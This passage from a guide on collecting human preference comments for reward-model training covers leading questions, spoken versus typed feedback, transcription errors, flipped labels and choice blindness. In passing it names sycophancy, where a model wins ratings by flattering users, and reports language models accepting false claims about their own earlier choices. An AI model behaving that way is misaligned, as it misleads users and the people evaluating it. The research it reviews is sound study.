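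The danger is that the model suggests the reason. In the earlier calculation, an unprompted "wrong day" raised the probability that the annotator valued accuracy, not brevity, from 0.5 to 0.86. Now suppose the model asks, "Was the wrong day a problem?" Nearly everyone would agree, let us say 95% of those who value accuracy and 80% of those who value brevity:

P(accuracy) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

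The annotator's "yes" is true and tells the developer almost nothing about what drove the rating.

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences by comparing interviewees' test answers with those of people who had written paragraphs. They saw no effect, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, so small shifts would have been hard to detect, and shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. They did not compare leading questions with neutral ones, and they warn that interactive questioning could make people give too much weight to a model's predictions. A developer who uses follow-up questions should start with open ones and save each question with its answer, so that a reply such as "yes, the wrong day" is not mistaken for something the annotator raised unprompted.

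### Whom to ask, and how many

PRISM participants judged answers to prompts they had written themselves, so they knew what they had wanted, which an outside annotator can only infer. Kirk and colleagues gave them no definition of a good answer, because the aim was to record disagreement on subjects such as religion and politics. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, by contrast, an entirely correct answer was "much better" than one with a major mistake, so annotators had to prefer the correct answer even if they liked the other's tone more.

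The person who wrote the prompt is not always the best judge of the response. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether someone else should do the rating to avoid sycophancy, where a model earns high ratings by agreeing with users or flattering them. But in a conversation of several turns, the prompt writer would then have to stop and wait for the other person. A team could instead have prompt writers judge tone and usefulness, and later ask someone else to check the facts.

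Some facts need an expert to check them. Anyone can compare B with the office notice, but few people can spot a subtle error in a proof. For HelpSteer3, annotators on science and mathematics tasks needed a relevant degree, and those on coding tasks needed experience as software engineers. Wang and colleagues did not have laypeople and specialists judge the same answers, so their results do not show how much the expertise added. After filtering, agreement was almost identical on the general and science tasks (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.896 and 0.894), but high agreement does not show that the judgments were correct.

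Even the company that manages the annotators may affect their ratings. Annotators from the firm Scale AI, who handled the English and coding tasks, mostly said that one answer was clearly better. Those from Translated, who handled the other languages, more often expressed slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

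Having several annotators judge each pair makes the ratings more reliable, but developers cannot average the comments. For HelpSteer3, three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose four annotators miss the wrong day and prefer B for its tone, with ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 2, while a fifth spots the error and gives −3. The filter removes the fifth rating, and the pair goes into the training data as a preference for B. Anyone reading the discarded comment, "It moved to Thursday", could check it against the notice in seconds. Developers should therefore read the comments attached to outlying ratings before discarding those ratings.

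### A sample form for the meeting example

The form below shows the notice and both summaries. The software puts the summaries in random order and stores a permanent label for each, so that "A" in a comment always refers to the same text. Annotators complete the items in the order shown, and later questions stay hidden until they have answered the earlier ones.

| Item on the form | Annotator's reply | Fault it guards against |
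|---|---|---|
| Can you judge these summaries from the notice? If not, what is missing? | Yes | Guesses that look like informed ratings |
| How good is each summary, from 1 to 5? | A: 4. B: 2 | A choice that hides whether both are good or both are bad |
| Which do you prefer, and by how much? (The weakest option is "negligibly better") | A, better | Ties caused by a coarse scale, and scores that conflict with the choice |
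| What most affected your score for A? Describe A only | Right day, but curt | Critiques that make no sense without the other summary |
| What most affected your score for B? Describe B only | Wrong day, it moved to Thursday | The same fault, and reasons suggested by a checklist |
| Why did you prefer the one you chose? | A has the right day, though B has a nicer tone | Loss of the comparison between the two |
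| Mark any words in B that should change, or press "something is missing" | "Tuesday" | A complaint that nobody can locate |
| What should B say instead? | "Thursday" | A fault with no remedy |
| Is there anything in B that a rewrite should keep? | The friendly tone | A low score that hides what B did well |
| How sure are you of your choice, and what could change your mind? | Sure, unless there was a later notice | Doubt that the developer never hears about |
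| Would you now change any score or your choice? | No | Ratings that shift unnoticed when people give reasons |

Eleven items are a lot to ask about two short summaries. A team could collect the scores and the choice for every pair, and show the rest of the form for a random fifth of pairs. It should ask the questions about marking, correcting and keeping text as often for summary A as for summary B, because an annotator who sees them only beside the lower-scoring summary will soon learn that a low score means more work.

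## Speaking or typing: what changes, and how recordings become data

Six items on the sample form need a reply in words. An annotator could probably speak these replies faster than type them, and might mention things they wouldn't bother to type. The closest controlled evidence comes from surveys of the public in which researchers randomly assigned people to speak or type their answers to open questions. These respondents weren't judging an AI model's output, and they could quit whenever they liked, which paid annotators have less reason to do.

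### Longer answers from fewer people

*Innovating the collection of open-ended answers* (Gavras, Höhne and colleagues, 2022) asked smartphone users in Germany six open questions about politics, such as what they thought of the chancellor. The study accepted only people who said they were willing both to type and to speak, then randomly assigned 3,373 of them to one or the other, of whom 2,402 finished. *We Need to Talk* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza, 2024) ran similar experiments in three Italian surveys, on artificial intelligence, public policy and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and collected 7,766 usable answers.

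*Testing the Use of Voice Input in a Smartphone Web Survey* (Revilla, Couper and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Spain that compared typing with recording on Android phones, and typing with dictation on iPhones. With dictation, the phone turns speech into text, which the person can edit before sending. The table's percentages for this experiment come from a review, *Expanding Survey Response Options* (Revilla and Couper, 2026).

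| Experiment | Losses when typing | Losses when speaking | Spoken answers compared with typed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavras and colleagues | 13% dropped out | 45% dropped out | Averages of 31 to 39 words per question, against 22 to 28 |
| Galasso and colleagues | 2% did not finish | 35% did not finish | About 25 words, against 11 |
| Revilla, Couper and colleagues, recording on Android | 2% answered none of six questions | 63% answered none | Longer and more elaborate, but with no new information |
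| Revilla, Couper and colleagues, dictation on iPhone | 3% answered none | 3% answered none | Fewer valid answers and less information |

Many people quit when asked to record their answers, even in the German survey, where everyone had agreed beforehand to speak. Those who stayed skipped 25% to 28% of the spoken questions, compared with less than 5% of the typed ones. Dictation on iPhones avoided this loss, but partly because 40% of the dictation group ignored the dictation button and typed on an average question.

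Revilla and Couper later asked people in another survey why they had not used their voice. The most common reason was the setting, such as having other people around. The next was finding it hard to express ideas aloud, and fewer people mentioned technical trouble. They had earlier found, in *Improving the Use of Voice Recording in a Smartphone Survey* (2021), that different instructions did not change how many questions people left unanswered. Asking people first whether they were somewhere they could record seemed more useful. A company can give its annotators a quiet room, but it can't do much for those who find it hard to explain themselves aloud, so the form should always include a text box.

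The losses also make the longer answers harder to interpret, because the people who stay may be more talkative. Galasso and colleagues found that men, people who had not retired and people who considered themselves good with technology were slightly more likely to keep speaking. Adjusting for these and other characteristics left the difference at about 14 words per answer, but talkativeness itself is harder to adjust for.

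### Dictating, recording or choosing

In the 2020 experiment, people recorded on one kind of phone and dictated on another, so any difference between the two methods could have come from the phones or their owners. Revilla and Couper removed this problem when they surveyed 1,145 people in Spain about nursing homes. They asked people to choose an answer from a list and then explain the choice, which resembles asking an annotator to justify a rating. One group could only type. The researchers asked a second group to dictate and a third to record, and offered a text box to anyone in either group who tried to skip the question. The fourth group could use any of the three methods.

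When people had a choice, only about 20% of those who answered used their voice. About 80% did so in the dictation group and 60% in the recording group, although the dictation figure counts everyone who pressed the button, including any who then typed. In the recording group, 15% abandoned the survey at the first of the two questions, more than in any other group.

People who stayed in the recording group gave the longest answers. They also mentioned more themes than people in the dictation or typing groups on the second question, but on the first question the difference was small and depended on who coded the answers. About 13% of the recording group's answers to the first question contained repetition, compared with 8% in the dictation group. Repetition makes a transcript tedious to read but doesn't remove information.

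However, each question had two parts, and fewer than 20% of valid answers covered both, with no reliable difference between people who spoke and people who typed. An annotator who has to use one recording to explain a score, suggest a correction and say what to keep will probably forget something too, so a spoken version of the form should have a separate recording button for each item.

The clearest gain was speed. The median time on the first question was 27 seconds in the recording group, 31 seconds in the dictation and free-choice groups, and 61 seconds in the typing group. These medians include people who gave up on speaking and typed, so they don't show exactly how long a spoken answer takes. But they suggest that annotators could record a comment, spend several seconds checking the transcript and still finish sooner than by typing.

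People may prefer typing even though recording is faster. Revilla and Couper describe a Dutch experiment in which Meitinger and colleagues let one group choose between typing and recording their answers. In that group, 94% typed. Of everyone in the experiment who recorded answers, 54% would rather have typed.

### What the extra words contain

A transcript can be twice as long because the speaker gave more reasons or because they rambled. Galasso and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each answer from 1 to 10 for informativeness, based on reasons, examples and attention to the complexity of the subject, and told it to ignore length. Spoken answers scored 0.67 points higher than typed ones, and the overall average was 3.4. GPT-3.5 also classed about 21% of spoken answers as highly informative, compared with 12% of typed ones.

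Language models can favour long texts even when told not to, so these scores are not conclusive. But the team also had people code the answers to a question about when workers should be able to retire. Typed answers more often proposed one rule for everyone, while spoken answers more often made the age depend on a person's job or circumstances. This kind of qualification would be valuable in a comment on an AI output, because a developer learns more from "too curt for a message to the whole office, but fine for a reminder to me" than from "too curt".

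Gavras and colleagues used software to sort the words in the answers into topics. On five of the six questions, people who spoke mentioned more topics each than people who typed. For example, when naming Germany's most important political problem, speakers averaged 2.07 topics and typists 1.70. But on five questions the typed answers as a group covered a wider range of topics, though the researchers could not test whether this difference was statistically significant. If annotators behave the same way, each spoken comment may cover more topics than a typed one but overlap more with other people's comments.

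Some of the extra material in the spoken answers described how people had arrived at their answers. This was among the ten most common topics for people who spoke on five of the six questions, but never for people who typed. Such descriptions are mostly of little use in a survey about politics, but they could help a developer interpret comments on AI outputs. From the comment "I liked B until I checked the date" on a summary, a developer could learn that the annotator valued the tone but valued accuracy more.

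Landesvatter (2024) found smaller benefits in a survey of 1,500 people in the United States. Spoken answers were longer for most questions but only slightly more informative, as measured partly by entropy (how unpredictable a text is). An earlier summary of the same research, *Open-Ended Survey Questions*, described the results on informativeness as mixed and concluded that audio was not "the supposed secret weapon" for learning people's motives. Spoken answers were shorter when other people were present and longer among people with more education. A team that treats length as a sign of care could therefore favour educated annotators who work alone.

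Speaking produces more useful comments overall only if few enough people stop answering. Suppose a team asks 100 people to type one answer each, and they behave like the Italian respondents. About 98 stay, and 12% of them give a highly informative answer, for a total of 12. If the team asks another 100 to speak, 65 stay, and about 21.5% of them give a highly informative answer, for a total of 14. That small advantage disappears if more than about one in seven of the remaining speakers submits an empty recording. In the German survey, people skipped more than a quarter of the spoken questions. A company that trains and pays its annotators should lose far fewer of them, so it would probably do better with speech than the surveys did.

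### Reading or hearing the answer

People can also either read or hear the answer they are judging. An annotator could read summary B and speak a comment, or hear a voice assistant read B aloud and type a comment. Unlike the survey experiments, which changed how people replied, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) changed how people received the answers.

One study used 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two answers from language models. A speech program read the answers aloud in one neutral voice. Of 106 people recruited in the United States, half were randomly assigned to read the answers and half to listen. An attention check removed those who preferred an obviously nonsensical answer, leaving 94 people and about nine ratings of each answer in each format.

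Both groups received the two answers one after the other, rated each on a slider from 1 to 100, and chose the one they preferred or called it a tie. They could also type a reason. Nobody gave spoken comments, so the experiment can't show whether they are better than typed ones.

Listeners took 136 seconds per pair, while readers took 79. But in the surveys, the groups that could speak were faster than the group that could only type. Annotators would therefore probably work fastest by reading the answers and speaking their comments.

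For each exchange, Broukhim and colleagues averaged the ratings in each format and compared the winners. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer in only 53 of the 100 exchanges, about as often as expected by chance. Much of this disagreement may be noise rather than an effect of hearing the answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the readers of 30 exchanges into two random halves, the halves agreed on the winner only 54% of the time. Two halves of the listeners agreed 56% of the time. Each half has only four or five ratings per answer, so its averages are noisier than the full group's, but the low agreement within each format still makes the 53 hard to interpret.

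There is better evidence that the format matters for particular exchanges. A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could vary between exchanges. The effect on the gap between the two answers' ratings had a standard deviation of 13 points across exchanges. Listening favoured the first answer in some exchanges and the second in others, with no clear overall direction.

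The typed reasons suggest why. Participants left 658, slightly more than one for every three pairs they judged. Listeners used "user" and "help" more often, while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Broukhim and colleagues think listeners may have paid more attention to whether an answer helped the person who asked, and readers to how much information it contained.

Readers and listeners disagreed most about the answers to a request for an interesting fact about fish. One answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers rated the longer answer 82 and the shorter one 48, whereas listeners rated them 58 and 91. A reader complained that the shorter answer "only gave one", while a listener thought the longer one "went off course". In another exchange, one answer ended with an irrelevant piece of made-up dialogue. Readers rated it 68 and the other answer 66, but listeners,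 who couldn't skip the dialogue, rated them 34 and 75.

The researchers chose these cases because the disagreement was so large, so the cases don't show what usually happens. But they do show how the reasons people gave could help a developer. The ratings for the fish answers show that readers and listeners disagreed, and the comments show that the disagreement was about whether extra facts were welcome.

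Across all exchanges, length mattered somewhat less to listeners than to readers. An answer one standard deviation longer than average received about 3.5 more points from listeners and 4.9 more from readers. Listeners also chose a winner on smaller differences. The gap between their two ratings averaged 28 points, compared with 42 for readers. A developer who counts any gap under 30 points as a tie will lose many of the listeners' real preferences from the training data.

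Sound quality also affected judgements. When listeners rated a clip's audio quality one standard deviation higher, they rated the answer about 8 points higher, even though they had a separate slider for sound. In a smaller follow-up with a more expressive voice, listeners' gaps were closer to readers'. A team should therefore store the format and the voice with every comment, because "too long" from someone who heard an answer may be a poor guide for training a model whose users will read its answers.

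### From a recording to a usable comment

Before recording, a team should tell annotators who will hear the recordings, whether a model will train on the voice or only on the words, and when the team will delete the audio. Annotators should also be able to listen to a recording and replace it. In the German survey, people could delete a whole recording but could not re-record part of it, so fixing one word meant starting again. Recording each item on the form separately would make this less annoying.

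The next step is transcription. Suppose the annotator makes one recording about summary B, and the speech recognizer mishears a word.

| Stage | The comment about B |
|---|---|
| What the annotator says | "It says Thurs... no, Tuesday, and that's not right, it moved to Thursday. Um, nicer tone than the other one, keep that." |
| Automatic transcript | "It says Thurs no Tuesday and that's now right it moved to Thursday um nicer tone than the other one keep that" |
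| Corrected and cleaned transcript | "It says Tuesday, and that's not right, it moved to Thursday. Nicer tone than the other one, keep that." |
| Linked record | "Tuesday" in B: wrong, should be "Thursday". Whole of B: nicer tone than A, keep |

The recognizer got almost every word right, yet "now right" reverses the judgement. The usual measure of transcription quality would hardly register the mistake. It is the word error rate,

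WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recognizer got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the person really said. Take the ten-word comment "The day is not right but keep the friendly tone". If the recognizer leaves out the first "the", the word error rate is 1/10, or 10%. If it leaves out "not", the rate is also 10%.

Other overall measures have the same weakness. Gavras and colleagues used Google's speech recognition, citing earlier research in which its transcripts of German political speeches had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with human transcripts. Cosine similarity typically compares how often each word appears in two texts, so missing one "nicht" ("not") in a long speech would barely change the score. Politicians giving speeches are probably also easier to transcribe than people talking into a phone at home.

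A reversed comment can do more damage than a lost one. In the earlier example, a half-trained reward model scored A one point above B, giving A a 73% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label pushes on the gap between two scores with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the opposite result. A correct label therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a reversed label narrows it with a strength of 0.73, so nearly three correct labels are needed to cancel one reversed label. This ratio is e^d for a gap of d, so reversed labels are most harmful in easy cases, where the model already scores the better output well above the other. If A is three points above B, cancelling one reversed label takes about 20 correct ones.

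This happens only if the developer derives the label from the comment. If the annotator also chose between A and B by clicking a button, a misheard "not" cannot change that choice. The rating can also expose the error. If B was given a score of 2 but the day is "now right" in the transcript, someone should listen to the recording.

Running two different recognizers and having a person listen wherever their transcripts differ on a negation, name, number or date works better than checking only the transcripts that contain "not", which misses comments where the recognizer dropped the word. For the meeting comment, the team could also give the recognizer the notice and both summaries to help it recognize the names and days they contain. However, if those texts mention "Tuesday", the recognizer may transcribe "Tuesday" when the annotator said "Thursday".

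The annotator is usually the best person to correct the transcript, because they know what they meant. The software could show it to them immediately, with negations and numbers in bold. As with dictation, they could then correct the text right away, and the team would still have the audio to settle doubts. The team should also check a random sample itself, since annotators in a hurry may approve transcripts without reading them carefully. If 2% of transcripts contain a reversed meaning, a person who checks 150 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Galasso and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper model to produce their transcripts, then checked every one by hand.

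The next step is to clean the transcript. Removing "um" is safe, as is removing "Thurs... no" when the annotator was correcting a slip of the tongue. But "I'd go for B... no, A" may show that the choice was close, so the team should keep the uncleaned transcript to recover this later. If a language model does the cleaning, it may remove expressions of doubt such as "I guess", or improve an annotator's weak argument. One safeguard is to let the model only delete words. A simple program can then confirm that the remaining words appear in the original transcript in the same order, and a person can review any deletion that includes "not", "maybe" or a number.

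Finally, the team has to connect each remark to the text it describes. People who speak while looking at a screen tend to say "this bit" or "the other one", which is unclear in a transcript. The software can record when the annotator opens each summary or highlights a word, using the same clock as the audio. If the annotator highlights "Tuesday" at 4.1 seconds and says "that's not right" at 4.8, the software can suggest that the remark refers to "Tuesday". The annotator still needs to confirm this, because people often talk about something after they have moved past it. Asking annotators to say "summary B" at the start of a recording is clumsier but more reliable.

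### What the voice adds to the words

A transcript leaves out prosody, the pitch, loudness, speed and pauses of speech. "Lovely tone" can be praise or sarcasm, and a long pause before "A, I suppose" suggests the annotator almost chose B. A developer could in theory use such cues to decide how much weight to give a comment.

The evidence that software can reliably extract emotional cues from speech is weak. Landesvatter asked people in the United States to explain how much they trusted the government, then analysed both the transcripts and the recordings. Software that analysed the words found negative sentiment in 59% to 62% of answers, depending on the program. Software that analysed the sound found very few emotional answers. People can criticize a government without sounding emotional, and they can probably criticize an AI-written summary the same way. The software may also have missed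 emotion that a person would have heard.

Other survey researchers have used the sound of people's voices to predict how interested they were in a question, but the predictions were only weakly associated with the interest people reported. Self-reports are imperfect too, but a developer who wants to know whether an annotator is interested, or sure of a choice, will probably learn more by asking.

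Results with learning programs are somewhat more encouraging. Knierim and colleagues ran two exploratory studies, one with voice feedback to a learning program and one with recordings of people playing Atari games. They concluded that prosody carried information about what was happening in the task. A sharp rise in a player's voice can coincide with a particular event, such as losing a life, but an annotator's sigh ten seconds into a comment about a summary is much harder to interpret.

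Researchers have trained robots on the words of spoken corrections, ignoring the tone. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi and colleagues used two policies to control a robot. One chose a short instruction in ordinary language, and the other turned it into movements. A person watching the robot could call out a correction, which immediately replaced the first policy's instruction. The team later trained that policy on these corrections so that it would choose better instructions without help.

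Speech suits this task because the person has to watch the robot, and typing would be too slow for a correction that may be useful for only a second or two. An annotator judging a summary can take their time, so the success of spoken corrections with robots is only limited evidence for using speech in text annotation. It is more relevant to outputs that play out over time. Someone watching an AI-generated video could say "the hand's wrong there" as the fault appears, and the software could use the time of the remark to find the frame.

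### Accents, privacy and the law

Speech recognizers tend to make more mistakes with accents and dialects that were rare in their training data. Gavras and colleagues measured answers in words instead of characters because strong accents and dialects can produce transcripts with missing word endings. A missing ending may not affect the word count, but it can reverse a comment's meaning if "isn't" is transcribed as "is".

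Filtering out bad transcripts can leave annotators with some accents underrepresented in the training data. Suppose 15% of the transcripts from annotators with a regional accent are too garbled to use, and 3% of everyone else's. If each group records 1,000 comments, discarding the garbled ones leaves 850 from the first group and 970 from the second. The reward model then learns less about what the first group wants. The team should measure transcription errors separately for each accent and have a person transcribe the recordings that the software garbles.

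Voice recordings also need more protection than ratings. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for collecting and using it. Stricter rules apply if the company processes the voice to identify the speaker. In the United States, Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone by their voice.

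The law may also limit the use of prosody. The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that used software to score its European annotators' voices for irritation or enthusiasm could break this rule even if the annotators consented. The prohibition would not cover transcribing their words, because transcription does not infer emotions.

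In Revilla and Couper's survey, the company that collected the recordings transcribed them immediately and gave the researchers only the text. This protected respondents, but the researchers could not check doubtful words against the audio. They acknowledge that transcription errors may have affected their results. An annotation team could keep the audio until the annotator and a checker have approved the transcript, then delete it. A team that wants to study prosody would have to keep the recordings longer and would need consent for that purpose.

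A comment can still identify the speaker after the audio is deleted. Galasso and colleagues found that people were about 3 percentage points more likely to mention personal experiences when they spoke, against an overall average of 8%. An annotator explaining why an answer about hospitals is wrong may mention an illness or an employer without thinking about who will read the transcript. The team should remove such details before training, because a model can memorize text, and deleting the transcript afterwards will not remove it from the model. Careful handling may also bring in more recordings, since in Revilla and Couper's survey, respondents who fully trusted that their answers would stay confidential were significantly more likely to answer by voice.

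## Checking whether a comment explains the rating

The comment "Wrong day, it moved to Thursday" is a claim about summary B, and anyone with the office notice can check it. If the annotator also says the wrong day is why they scored B a 2, that is a claim about their own thinking, which can't be checked against the notice. They may have given B a 2 because they disliked its length, and found the wrong day only when they looked for something to write.

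A comment that gives the right day is enough to correct B, but a developer who wants a reward model to learn what annotators value also needs the comment to give the real reason for the rating. The earlier calculation about accuracy and brevity assumed that it did.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would defend a choice they had not made. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each participant chose the better of two answers in 20 short exchanges from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the participant one answer on a new page, said they had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected. The pages did not show the other answer or use the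 labels A and B, so participants could catch the swap only by remembering what they had chosen.

Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Their reasons after missed swaps were about as long as their reasons for genuine choices and took about as long to write, so a developer could not have found the missed swaps by looking for short or hurried comments. One participant preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

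Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a swap. A confabulated reason is a sincere explanation that does not describe what caused the choice. To see how many of the reasons were confabulated, Wu had language models sort them by which answer each one described, then checked the results by hand.

| Category | Swaps | What participants wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 | That they had not chosen this answer |
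| Recall | 69 | Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen |
| Accepted | 42 | Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected |
| Generic | 71 | Remarks that could fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 42 Accepted reasons clearly defend the wrong answer. In the Recall cases, which make up 62% of the 111 missed swaps with a specific reason, people described the answer they had actually preferred, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. Those reasons may have been good. The Generic remarks would be of little use to a developer even without a swap.

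The 91% figure also overstates how many people the swaps fooled. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and nine more described the trick only in a questionnaire at the end, so 40% showed some awareness. Some of them may have noticed but assumed the website had made a mistake. The pairs were also hard to judge. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and people probably lose track of a choice more easily when neither answer seems much better.

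The study is a small preprint by a single author. Real annotation software doesn't swap answers, and it often keeps both on the screen. The experiment shows that annotators can write convincing reasons that played no part in their choice, but it doesn't show how often they do so under normal conditions.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested the effect of wrong preference labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at about 16% reversed labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy on new pairs changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% reversed labels and by 4.5 points at 30%, so a team that monitors only accuracy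 could miss the problem.

The Bradley–Terry formula should produce some of this shrinkage. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, and an error reverses one label in ten. A then wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between their scores falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still ranks first.

Wu's next test is more worrying. Each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The more labels were reversed, the smaller the picks' advantage over a random answer. Yet even the worst reward models scored their own picks higher when they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who saw only those scores would think the picks were getting better.

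Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. The earlier arithmetic on misheard comments gave the opposite result, but it covered only the effect of one label at one moment in training. Errors on close pairs may matter more over a full training run.

Wu's two experiments are only loosely connected. The software recorded each participant's choice before swapping the answers, so when a participant missed the swap, the comment was misleading but the label was still correct. The reversed-label results would apply if a developer inferred the preference from the comment, or if defending the wrong answer changed the annotator's later choices. Wu cites earlier research in which swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices.

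Language models can also defend choices they did not make. Wu had fifteen models choose an answer and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu had the models choose without giving a reason, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These models are no longer current, but a team that uses newer ones to judge answers could run the same test.

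### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations. In one experiment, which Wu summarizes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by working out what could plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

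An annotator is more likely to realize that a wrong day affected their rating than that they preferred A because it came first or had more headings. PRISM participants favoured headings but seldom mentioned them.

In the first choice-blindness experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. Each participant made 15 choices and explained six of them. For three of those six, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately and 26% in total, including those they mentioned later. Their explanations for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty and emotion. *How something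 can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a second experiment with 80 people, which had a similar detection rate of 27.5%.

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment but added an interview after one of each participant's three swapped choices. The interviewer kept the photograph face down and helped the participant recall what they had seen and felt while choosing, steering them away from justifying the choice. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. However, a participant could detect a swap by remembering the face they chose, without knowing why they preferred it. Few teams could afford a trained interviewer for every comment, but they could ask raters "What did you notice when you began to prefer A?" instead of "Why is A better?", which may lead people to justify their choice.

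Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980. They argued that people can accurately report what they are thinking during a task, but often have to reconstruct their reasons when they explain themselves afterwards. The speaker should voice their thoughts without stopping to explain them, because explaining can change how they do the task, just as asking for reasons can change a rating. An annotator who thinks aloud while reading might say "Thursday... but B has Tuesday" before choosing a score. The remark can't be an excuse for the score, because they haven't given one yet, but something else may still have decided the score.

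More recent evidence suggests that people often do know what influenced them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine qualities, such as the size of a home or the plot of a film. Participants then reported how much each quality had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights they had estimated from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

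Participants could have worked out the weights by thinking back over their choices. To test this, the researchers showed the choices to other people and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The participants' reports still explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as these observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films, so the participants evidently knew something that the choices alone did not reveal.

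This task was easier than commenting on AI outputs because the researchers listed the qualities, told participants in advance to notice how they were choosing, and asked for numbers instead of words. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single quality, which is easy to report, but the average correlation was still at least 0.75 among the other participants. Annotators can probably report the influence of an obvious fault, such as a wrong day, fairly well. Developers should trust them less about order, length and layout, which can affect a choice without seeming like good reasons for it.

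### What annotators read

A developer can also check whether the annotator read the text that their comment is about. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PreferRead from 1,000 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, so three people saw every pair. The software blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer and recorded how long the pointer stayed on each word.

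Participants went back to a section they had already read in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, compared with 25.4% for the answer they rejected. They also skipped more words in rejected answers (21.7 on average, against 15.6), mostly near the end. Critiques of rejected answers may therefore be based on less reading. If an annotator rejects answer B because it leaves out the room number, a checker should look for the number in B's last sentence.

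Annotators reread more often when they agreed with each other and switched between the two answers more often when they disagreed. A team could therefore ask for fuller comments when someone keeps switching, since the choice may have been close. But the differences were modest, with annotators who disagreed moving between sections 2.56 times on average, compared with 2.42 for those who agreed.

These records are more useful for doubting a comment than for confirming it. If someone writes "wrong day" but never uncovered the word "Tuesday", the comment probably did not come from their own reading. But spending a long time on "Tuesday" would not prove that the word decided their score. One PreferRead participant lingered over a bizarre statement about using mayonnaise as a weapon and still chose the answer that contained it.

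PreferRead participants chose their reasons from a short list, so the dataset can't show how well free-form comments match what people read. The blurring also made reading unnatural, and some participants complained that it slowed them down.

Another check is whether the comment describes a real difference between the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find common differences between paired answers, such as whether they recommend eco-friendly options. A language model then compared these differences with annotators' explanations for 5,000 choices. The explanation matched at least one of the four differences detected in that pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when four differences not detected in the pair were used instead.

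Annotators' explanations therefore often describe real differences between the answers. But anyone who has read both answers can name a real difference, even one that didn't affect their choice. An explanation that fails to match may still give the true reason, because the method tracks only a few dozen differences and some explanations are very short.

### Contradictions, stock phrases and missing comments

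If an annotator gives B a 2 and writes only "Lovely tone", they may have made a mistake or thought the wrong day was too obvious to mention. The developer should ask them before changing the score or the comment.

Writing "good response" under fifty different answers suggests that an annotator is rushing, but short comments are not always careless. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes a dataset in which one annotator wrote detailed explanations while another usually wrote short phrases such as "irrelevant" and "paraphrases". Such a phrase is still useful if the annotator uses it only where it applies. Teams should therefore judge comments by whether they fit the answers they describe, not by their length. Requiring a minimum comment length can also affect some groups more than others. Wang and colleagues found that justifications for HelpSteer3's multilingual tasks averaged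 144 characters, against 215 for the whole dataset.

A developer can check whether optional comments come mainly from people with strong views by comparing how often people comment at each score. Suppose 60% of annotators who give an answer a 1 leave a comment, but only 15% of those who give a 3 do. Weighting each comment on a 3 four times as heavily as each comment on a 1 would make up for the difference in comment rates. It would not help if the annotators who didn't comment had different reasons for their scores from those who did.

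### Comments written by a chatbot

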